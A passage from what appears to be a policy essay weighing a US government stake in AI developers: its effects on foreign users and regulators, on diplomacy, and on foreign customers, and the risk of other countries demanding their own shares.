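An American fund would pay nothing to people in other countries, although looser American rules could expose them to the same accidents and cyberattacks as Americans. As customers of the developers, they would also help pay for the fund. The Windfall Clause avoids some of this unfairness because it is meant to benefit humanity broadly.

A public stake might make American developers harder for foreign regulators to deal with. European Union law allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The maximum fine for OpenAI would be about $1.5 billion, and the public's share of that, with a 5% stake, would be $75 million. That sum is small, but American diplomats would be defending a company that their government partly owned. They already have many reasons to support American companies, and did so when Ghana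 raised its gold royalties, so the stake would probably make only a modest difference.

A public stake could matter more to foreign customers. Another country's army or health service might hesitate to depend on a developer with US government directors on its board, and might choose a local or open-weight model instead. Non-voting shares would reduce this worry, although the US government can already restrict foreign access to American models, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

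Other governments could also ask for shares in exchange for access to their markets. If ten countries each insisted on an undiluted 5%, the current owners would keep only half of the company, the same share that Sanders's levy would leave them.
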